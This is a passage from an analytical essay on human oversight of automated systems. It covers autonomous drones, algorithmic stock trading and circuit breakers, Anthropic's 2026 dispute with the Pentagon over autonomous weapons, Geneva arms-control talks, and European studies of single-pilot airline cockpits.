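Drones of the last type have reportedly killed people at least twice. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian test around 2024 in which ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers, probably the first people killed this way. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets within an area people had selected. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. He has an interest in making such weapons sound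 effective, so this account needs some caution.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

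A pilot might have avoided the building or noticed the civilians, but would also have needed to care about them. In 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the people controlling Russian drones had deliberately attacked civilians in Kherson province.

These two cases show that Ukraine had at least tested drones that select human targets, and that Russia had used an experimental drone to look, without a pilot's guidance, for a type of object. They don't show that either army was doing so routinely by late 2026. Such attacks are also hard to count. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies under jamming, nobody may be able to verify what it detected or targeted, even afterwards.

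### Judgment before and during an attack

Jamming gives armies a practical reason to want autonomous weapons, and some supporters also make an ethical case for them. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical, provided the people who use them are experienced and know the laws of war. He therefore thinks a ban would be counterproductive.

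Michael Santoro, a management professor, questions the value of last-moment human approval in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He gives the example of soldiers who have been warned of a threat involving a white van and then see one. If they can identify which movements make a van suspicious, engineers can in principle teach a model to look for them. If they can't, they are relying on intuition under stress. Santoro would have people decide in advance how to balance the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing someone harmless. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each target.

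This argument is persuasive when the operator knows nothing that the system doesn't, but less so when a person could find something missing from the database, such as a school's website. Human designers can also build a bad balance of risks into a system, which then applies it very consistently.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human judgment by describing a case in which it failed. In 2009 Ramos commanded an American Ranger platoon that had been fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan for 20 hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching, and snipers and a machine-gun team reported seeing movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

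Ramos accepts that an AI might have prevented this by spotting contradictions in the reports, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But someone crouching beside a city street might be a child playing, an injured person or a fighter planting a bomb. Ramos argues that telling them apart requires understanding people and their intentions, which more data and computing power won't provide.

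The story fits that conclusion poorly, because a capable and experienced human had several sources of information and still chose wrongly. It better supports the argument for accountability, because Ramos immediately told a superior officer that the decision and the responsibility were his own. After an autonomous drone kills civilians, it may be unclear who could honestly claim that responsibility.

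Most of this disagreement is about competence. Deptula expects machines to follow the laws of war well, while Ramos doubts that they can recognise who is a threat in a crowded street. Better evidence could narrow that dispute, but the evidence so far doesn't favour the optimists. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI in targeting reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased after the US began using it, though this doesn't show that the AI was the cause.

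The value veto raises the separate question of whether someone should refuse to strike a target the machine has identified correctly. Santoro leaves most of that judgment to people who set the rules beforehand. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, likewise urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole process of an attack instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. If a drone will fly through jamming, people may be able to make decisions only before launch.

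Lavender shows the risk of relying on those earlier decisions. The officers who spoke to Abraham said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders set a general limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant. The Israeli military says that it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. If the officers are right, people made the moral judgment once for thousands of strikes, before anyone knew who would be in the house.

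## Stock trading: humans removed from trades and kept for emergencies

Stock markets also depend on limits that people set in advance, because software trades too fast for anyone to approve each decision. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited trading as a field where speed had already forced people out of the decision process. But regulators require exchanges and brokers to install controls that automatically slow or stop trading, and some of these give people time to step in.

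### From the trading floor to software

Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most trading in its listed shares. Each stock had a *specialist*, who matched buyers with sellers and had to trade with their firm's money when nobody else would, to prevent sudden price swings. Patrick Healy, a former trading executive, says in InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* that a specialist who failed to do this "got canned".

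These people were not always dependable. In the crash of October 1987, investors complained that dealers on Nasdaq, the rival market, had stopped answering their phones. In 2004, five NYSE specialist firms paid more than $240 million to settle charges that they had put their own trades ahead of their customers'.

A rule had protected the floor from faster competitors. Other markets generally couldn't trade at a worse price than the NYSE's quote, even if a person needed several seconds to honour that quote. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ended this protection for manual quotes, and the NYSE automated the next year. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) shows how quickly trading in NYSE-listed shares changed:

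| Measure | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the trading | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| NYSE's average time to carry out a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day on all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

Over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, 22.1 million trades is about 940 per second. If a person took ten seconds to approve each one, the market would need more than 9,000 people approving trades at once. The SEC cautioned that its figures don't show whether the change was good for long-term investors.

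### Why the fastest trader wins

*High-frequency trading* has no settled definition, but it usually means using software that sends and cancels huge numbers of orders and holds shares only briefly. Many firms that trade this way are market-makers, which offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one.

Suppose a market-maker offers shares in the freight company at $100.01, and then news arrives that makes them worth $100.05. Anyone who buys before the market-maker withdraws the offer gains four cents a share. Exchanges generally fill orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis, so rivals race to buy while the market-maker races to cancel. If a person has to approve the cancellation, the rivals will always buy first.

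Few fields put stronger pressure on firms to remove the human than stock trading, because a slow market-maker loses money on some trades as well as missing others. If it earns one cent a share on an ordinary trade and loses four cents a share when a faster rival beats it, it loses money overall once rivals beat it on more than a fifth of its trades.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races for the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. They used the exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel and so show who lost each race. Each stock had about one race a minute, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

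The average race was worth only about half the smallest price step the exchange allowed, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are together worth around $5 billion a year worldwide. They also estimate that eliminating the races, for instance by holding frequent auctions, would cut the market's cost of providing liquidity by 17%. Trading firms therefore need this speed to compete with fast rivals, even though investors don't need it.

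Traders have since become faster. Digital AI Finance's *Latency & Performance* gives a minimum reaction time of 2,787 nanoseconds, or about 2.8 millionths of a second, on the trading system of the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, roughly 90,000 times as long.

The consultancy Celent describes data in which the fastest traders on Eurex, Deutsche Börse's futures exchange, cut their reaction times from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years. These figures probably leave out the time a signal spends in the exchange's own network. Some were below zero, which a trader can achieve by starting to send a message before knowing whether it will want the trade. Eurex tightened its limits on such messages from April 2026 but denied that this was a ban, according to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch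 amounts to a CST ban, sources say* (2025).

People still decide what many large investors buy and sell. A fund manager might decide to sell $1 billion of shares and have software split the sale into thousands of small orders. The manager approves the plan but not the individual trades, much as a programmer approves a coding agent's plan.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, one such plan contributed to a crash. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the crash in findings published that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists those findings with the staff's other reports.

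At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The group set its software to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The group had earlier sold the same number of contracts by combining manual trading with software that took account of price and time, and that sale had taken more than five hours.

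High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's software sold faster, even though investor demand hadn't grown. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Prices had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

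Individual stocks had no such pause. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically after the sharp price moves, and staff then had to decide whether it was safe to continue. Checking was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market. Some orders were filled at placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, so human intervention undid some of the damage.

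Nobody has fully settled the cause of the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large fake orders that contributed to it, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing. But the events show that human caution can worsen a crash if firms pause to think at different times.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through a fault in the software that divided its customers' orders into smaller ones. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

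Knight had written new code for an NYSE programme that began that day, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight hadn't used since 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once activated the function. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, so the function no longer stopped at that point.

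Staff had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent 97 emails mentioning an error in the old function, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Over the next 45 minutes, the faulty server turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders and made about four million trades. Knight bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others that it mostly didn't own. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. But their monitoring screen lagged behind the market, gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, which staff had to know already.

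Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They guessed that the new code was responsible and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting from the market would have stopped the losses, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

The account collecting these positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million per second, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight bore most of the loss and soon merged with a rival. It had a strong financial reason to install a working limit, which suggests that making firms pay for their mistakes isn't always enough to get them to install safeguards.

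### How the brakes work

An American rule from 2010 already required the kind of limit Knight lacked. The broker's software must check each order before it reaches an exchange and reject it if its price or size is unreasonable, if it duplicates another order, or if it would take the customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. People set and review the limits, and the chief executive certifies the system every year, but nobody looks at ordinary orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under this rule.

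*Circuit breakers* halt trading after a large price move. The first response to the flash crash was to pause trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2010) describes Nasdaq's version of this rule. Regulators later replaced the pauses with price bands. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* gives the overnight thresholds for American share futures.

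| Market | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Large American stocks | Price stays at the edge of its band, usually 5% from the recent average, for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause |
| All American stocks | S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13% | 15-minute halt each time, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
| All American stocks | S&P 500 falls 20% | Market closes for the day |
| American share futures, overnight | 3.5% move within an hour | Two-minute pause |
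| American share futures, overnight | 7% move | Trading continues, but only within the 7% limit |

During the CME's brief pauses in futures trading, customers can submit, change and cancel orders, as CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* explains. The exchange uses those orders to calculate a likely reopening price. If this price is still outside the permitted range, the pause continues for another interval, up to a maximum number of times. Customers in the related options market can only cancel orders during the pause, according to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*.

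### Whether a pause brings back human judgment

A 15-minute halt gives a fund manager time to find out whether a price fell because of bad news or faulty software, and gives a trading firm time to disconnect a broken system. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, called for "deep breath mechanisms" for this purpose in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. People also choose the thresholds that trigger a halt, so they exercise judgment over the whole market even though they no longer approve trades. Narayanan and Kapoor count circuit breakers as human control for this reason.

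But nobody decides whether a particular fall deserves a halt, because the software stops trading after a 7% fall whether a war or a typing error caused it. Trading firms' software can also prepare new orders during a five-second pause, which hardly any person could do. The pause on 6 May 2010 seems to have worked with little new human judgment, by giving buyers' systems time to return.

Trading restarts after a 15-minute halt even if everyone ignores it, so people are on the loop at most. The longer halts make that position more useful than it was for Knight's staff, who had to diagnose a fault while it cost them about $170,000 a second.

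### Evidence from crashes

When share futures fell sharply in December 2018, the CME imposed several ten-second pauses and afterwards credited them with "preventing even harder moves", according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). This may be true, but exchanges naturally speak well of their own safeguards, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pauses.

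A 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered the American market-wide halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days, the index closed even lower. It never reached the second threshold of 13%, and trading resumed each time without a repeat of the absurd prices of 2010. The halts didn't stop investors from selling, but they may have helped keep the selling orderly.

China had a much worse experience with trading halts in January 2016. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rules. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had a reason to sell before they lost the chance, which economists call a *magnet effect*. Pauses in individual stocks can also cause trouble. American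 markets had nearly 1,300 of them on 24 August 2015, which made it hard to price funds that held the paused stocks.

On 6 November 2026, after a fall in American technology shares, South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, dropped more than 8% within about three minutes of the opening. The exchange halted trading for 20 minutes, its tenth use of a circuit breaker that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Soon after trading resumed, the exchange also restricted computerised "program" selling, as Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports. This restriction held back software while leaving other trading open. The halt had evidently not ended the pressure to sell, but investors were reacting to real news about the AI industry, so the lower prices weren't necessarily a mistake for it to correct.

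### One rule for every exchange

On the day of the flash crash, the NYSE slowed trading in some stocks so that people could respond. Other exchanges kept trading the same stocks at full speed, and orders went there. An exchange that pauses alone loses business and may not protect its customers.

Five weeks later, the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Trading Pauses* (2010) approved the same pause for twelve exchanges at once. A companion rule covered off-exchange trading. No exchange could then win orders by staying open while others paused, so none had a competitive reason to drop the pause.

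Brokers had faced the same problem. Checking an order takes a little time, and before the 2010 rule some brokers let fast customers skip the check. Competition was leading these brokers to drop even automatic safeguards, until one regulator required every broker to use them.

The brakes also last because they disrupt trading so little. Ten 20-minute halts take up about 0.2% of a year's trading hours, and a halt doesn't put any trader behind a rival. Requiring a person to approve every trade would be far more disruptive, and traders could move much of their business abroad, beyond the regulator's reach.

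Circuit breakers exist to keep prices orderly. If a freight company's shares rise because it has dismissed its dispatchers, trading software will buy them, and no circuit breaker will halt trading as long as the price rises smoothly. A floor specialist wouldn't have intervened either, since the job was to keep trading orderly whatever the company did. Investors can still refuse to own the shares, as some funds do with tobacco or weapons companies. They decide before any order reaches the market, so they can take as long as they like.

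## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. An AI company that wants its customers to keep a human in the loop cannot force its competitors to require this too, whereas the SEC could impose the same trading pause on twelve exchanges at once.

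### What the directive requires

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's standard does not require a human to approve each strike. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive sets conditions for building and using such weapons, but a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it doesn't prohibit any particular one. An officer who chose an area and a type of target before launching a drone could arguably meet the standard without taking any further part in the attack.

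Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. Some flexibility makes sense, because a Patriot crew under missile attack can't exercise the same judgment as an officer planning a strike. But the vagueness lets officials claim more than the directive requires. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", although the directive's own definition contradicts this.

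The policy is also easy to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security.

### The refusal

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, with terms that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then pressed Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

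Dario Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. On weapons, he wrote that the best current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that the safeguards needed to oversee fully autonomous weapons didn't exist yet. He did not object to the partly autonomous drones that Ukraine uses, and he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

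Amodei's case for the restriction is mostly about competence, so it gets weaker as models improve. Amoroso and Tamburrini, by contrast, would object even to a perfectly accurate machine deciding who dies. Anthropic was defending the human's role during a cyborg period and left open what should happen afterwards.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement and only wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On this account, the dispute was about who sets the limits. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the human operator and the chain of command were responsible for lawful use.

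The government has a good case. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't switch off a system during an operation. A restriction that depends on one company's managers is a fragile safeguard, since the next chief executive could drop it.

But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law restricts autonomous weapons so little. No American statute requires a person to approve each strike, and the directive permits weapons that attack without approval. So the Pentagon's terms covered the use that Anthropic had refused, whether or not anyone planned it. If Congress had already required human approval, Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's wording on weapons without conceding anything.

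### What the rivals accepted

On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Officials more often apply that label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). American forces used Claude in the war against Iran, which began the next day.

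Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes on classified networks. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order and said it had kept a ban on directing autonomous weapons. But the wording it published bans using OpenAI's models to direct such weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive doesn't require human control of each strike, so OpenAI's terms forbid much less than Anthropic's did.

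OpenAI pointed to two further protections. It said that its contract refers to the policies in force at the time, so loosening the directive later wouldn't change the contract's terms. It also said that its models would run only in data centres, not on the weapons themselves.

Keeping a model in a data centre should stop it from steering a drone that has lost its radio link, but not from choosing targets for drones that are still connected. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the lethal decision increasingly happens in the software that assigns targets. They want the directive to treat that software as a weapon in its own right.

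### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. But she permanently blocked the government from labelling Anthropic a security risk over a contract dispute, ordering every agency to drop it, or telling military contractors to end unrelated business with it.

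On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the risk label, finding "ample support" for it. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering what to do next (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Both rulings can stand because the government applied the label under two separate laws, and each court reviewed one. The appeals ruling kept Anthropic out of military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

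Neither case addressed whether a weapon needs a human. Even Lin's ruling protects only a supplier's freedom to refuse a customer's terms without punishment, and the customer can still buy the same service from another supplier.

### What the refusal changed

The refusal doesn't seem to have kept any weapon out of service. Small drones that find their own targets can run on cheap onboard chips and don't need a large language model. Anthropic's contract was also small compared with the Pentagon's spending plans. Bondar and Mande report that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones for all the services, started in late 2025 with $225 million. Its budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 270 times the value of Anthropic's contract.

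In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. A 30 November memo scheduled it to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Anthropic did cause some difficulty for the Pentagon, which had to replace a model that its officers were using in a war. But a refusal gives a supplier leverage only while switching is hard, and the June memorandum should make switching easier. Under the memorandum, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must quickly bring in models from several suppliers. Their contracts must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

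A restriction like Anthropic's can hold only if every capable supplier insists on it. Suppose six companies could supply a good enough model, and each independently has a 70% chance of insisting on the restriction. The chance that all six insist is about 12%. If the treatment of Anthropic lowers each company's chance to 50%, the chance that all six insist falls below 2%.

Rival companies made Anthropic's refusal ineffective, but the pressure to drop the restriction came from the Pentagon, which could punish a supplier as well as stop buying from it. A freight company that keeps its human dispatcher may lose business, but its customers can't tell other firms to stop dealing with it.

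Bondar and Mande, who want the military to move faster, argue that it should own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to protect itself from decisions by chief executives. They also warn that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every attack. But the same paper says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission by itself, and that Russia has come closest. An army can therefore feel pressure to keep up before its rival has a finished weapon.

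### A legal minimum in Congress

The refusal had a clearer effect on politics. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to a set of rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee added to its draft of the annual defence bill in June. Liang describes what they would require:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails.
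- The weapon must keep records of how it selected its targets.
- The Pentagon must test weapons against realistic opponents and keep a register of failures and near misses.

The committee's text would also forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Democrats wrote most of these provisions, but the Republican majority accepted them. In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

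Putting the phrase about human judgment into law would stop a defence secretary from deleting it, which would be useful while the Pentagon is rewriting its directive. But the bill defines the phrase no more precisely than the directive does. The requirement that an operator be able to stop the weapon could matter more. Read strictly, it would rule out a drone that keeps attacking after jamming has cut its radio link. A manufacturer could argue that a timer that ends the attack counts as a way to stop it, and the Pentagon would probably agree.

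Enforcement could be weak too. The Pentagon office that would test these weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House defence committee's version of the bill would mostly require the Pentagon to consider the same issues when it revised the directive. Congress had not passed a final bill by early December.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that a law making humans central to decisions about force is a good example of where Congress could make a difference. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that any policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing. A law would solve the problem that Anthropic couldn't, because it would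 bind every American supplier at once, but it wouldn't bind Russia or China.

### Geneva, November 2026

A treaty could bind them if they joined it. In November, the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the main proposal shrank over five days:

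| Time | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but no settled legal force |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

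A clear majority had backed the first version. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes that the United States also helped weaken the text. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that an expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Russia or the United States can still veto that step.

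Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce. Armies that face jamming would still gain by cheating. Inspectors would struggle to catch them because the same drone could wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on its software.

States that want a treaty can write one elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the landmine treaty but left it in 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

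## Airline cockpits and the EU AI Act: humans required by law

In the European Union, every airline must have two pilots on any commercial passenger plane with jet engines or more than nine passenger seats. Diplomats in Geneva couldn't agree on a similar requirement for human control of weapons. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of many AI systems, but it demands much less proof that the human can do the job.

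### From five people to two

A long-haul airliner of the late 1940s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better radios and navigation equipment made the radio operator and navigator unnecessary. The flight engineer remained longer, monitoring the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure and dealing with faults. By the early 1980s, computers could monitor those systems, alert the pilots to a fault and list the steps for handling it.

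American pilots' unions wanted to keep a third crew member in the cockpit. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that new airliners designed for two pilots were safe without a third crew member, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared.

The second pilot is harder to replace because much of the job is watching the first. While one flies, the other checks the instruments and the flying pilot's decisions, and either can take over if the other falls ill. A second pilot also gives some protection against a colleague who means harm. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

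### One pilot for the cruise

Travel Tomorrow reports that between 2019 and 2022, the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. The industry calls this *extended minimum-crew operations*. Airlines now put a third or fourth pilot on very long flights so that the crew can take turns resting, and they might save the extra pilots' salaries if one of two pilots could sleep.

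EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study the idea. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) went through the events that can occur on a flight, from a routine radio call to a fire, and considered how a pilot flying alone would cope compared with two pilots together. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a survey of European pilots, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They studied a version in which the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes.

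Flying alone was tiring and dull. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The resting pilot isn't much use at first either. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Crews in the simulator handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be harder, because at 35,000 feet people can typically act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

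A lone pilot may also become ill without anyone noticing. In an older simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would arrive, on average, seven and a half minutes after it began, and might not recognise the signs. Cargo flights may have no attendants. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation, and expected pilots to reject intrusive sensors.

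They found no replacement for cross-checking. In one experiment, a pilot who was alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. This is a single case, but catching such mistakes is part of a second pilot's job.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that the industry could not currently demonstrate "an equivalent level of safety" with one pilot at the controls. This is a weaker claim than saying such flights would be dangerous. The researchers couldn't judge how well some of the new systems would work because manufacturers hadn't given them the details. But manufacturers have to prove that one pilot is as safe as two, so the uncertainty counts against them. Companies that make coding agents could drop approval prompts without proving anything to a regulator.

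EASA now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpit" technology and show that it improves safety on two-pilot flights before the agency considers single-pilot flights. In January 2025 it had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for years without regulators' support.

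### Why the second pilot is still there

No airline can gain an advantage by dropping the second pilot, because the law forbids all of them to do it. A shared rule also keeps stock exchanges from abandoning their circuit breakers. Aviation rules are fairly easy to enforce, because regulators approve each type of aircraft for a minimum crew, and an empty seat in the cockpit is much easier to spot than a changed setting in a drone's software.

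Small business jets give some idea of what happens under looser rules. For about 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had an exemption that let some pilots fly older Cessna Citation jets alone. It ended the exemption in September 2026, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). By October the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow these flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). Private jets are a poor guide to airlines, but the episode suggests that demand for single-pilot flying won't disappear on its own.

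Unions have kept up their opposition to smaller cockpit crews. ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that EASA's change of course hadn't ended the push for them. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, its civil aviation chair, Sara Nelson, calls the proposal "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Unions know the work well, but they also have jobs to protect. They failed to save the flight engineer's position, so they probably couldn't save the second pilot's without evidence like EASA's. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, quoted the EASA study in its case to the Assembly of the UN's aviation agency.

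The effects of public trust and liability are harder to judge. AviTrader (2023) reported that solo flying was already causing public fear. Passengers might still accept it if tickets were cheaper. Under the Montreal Convention, airlines must usually compensate the families of passengers who die in a crash. This gives airlines a strong reason to fly safely, but it wouldn't make them keep a second pilot if they and their insurers believed one was enough.

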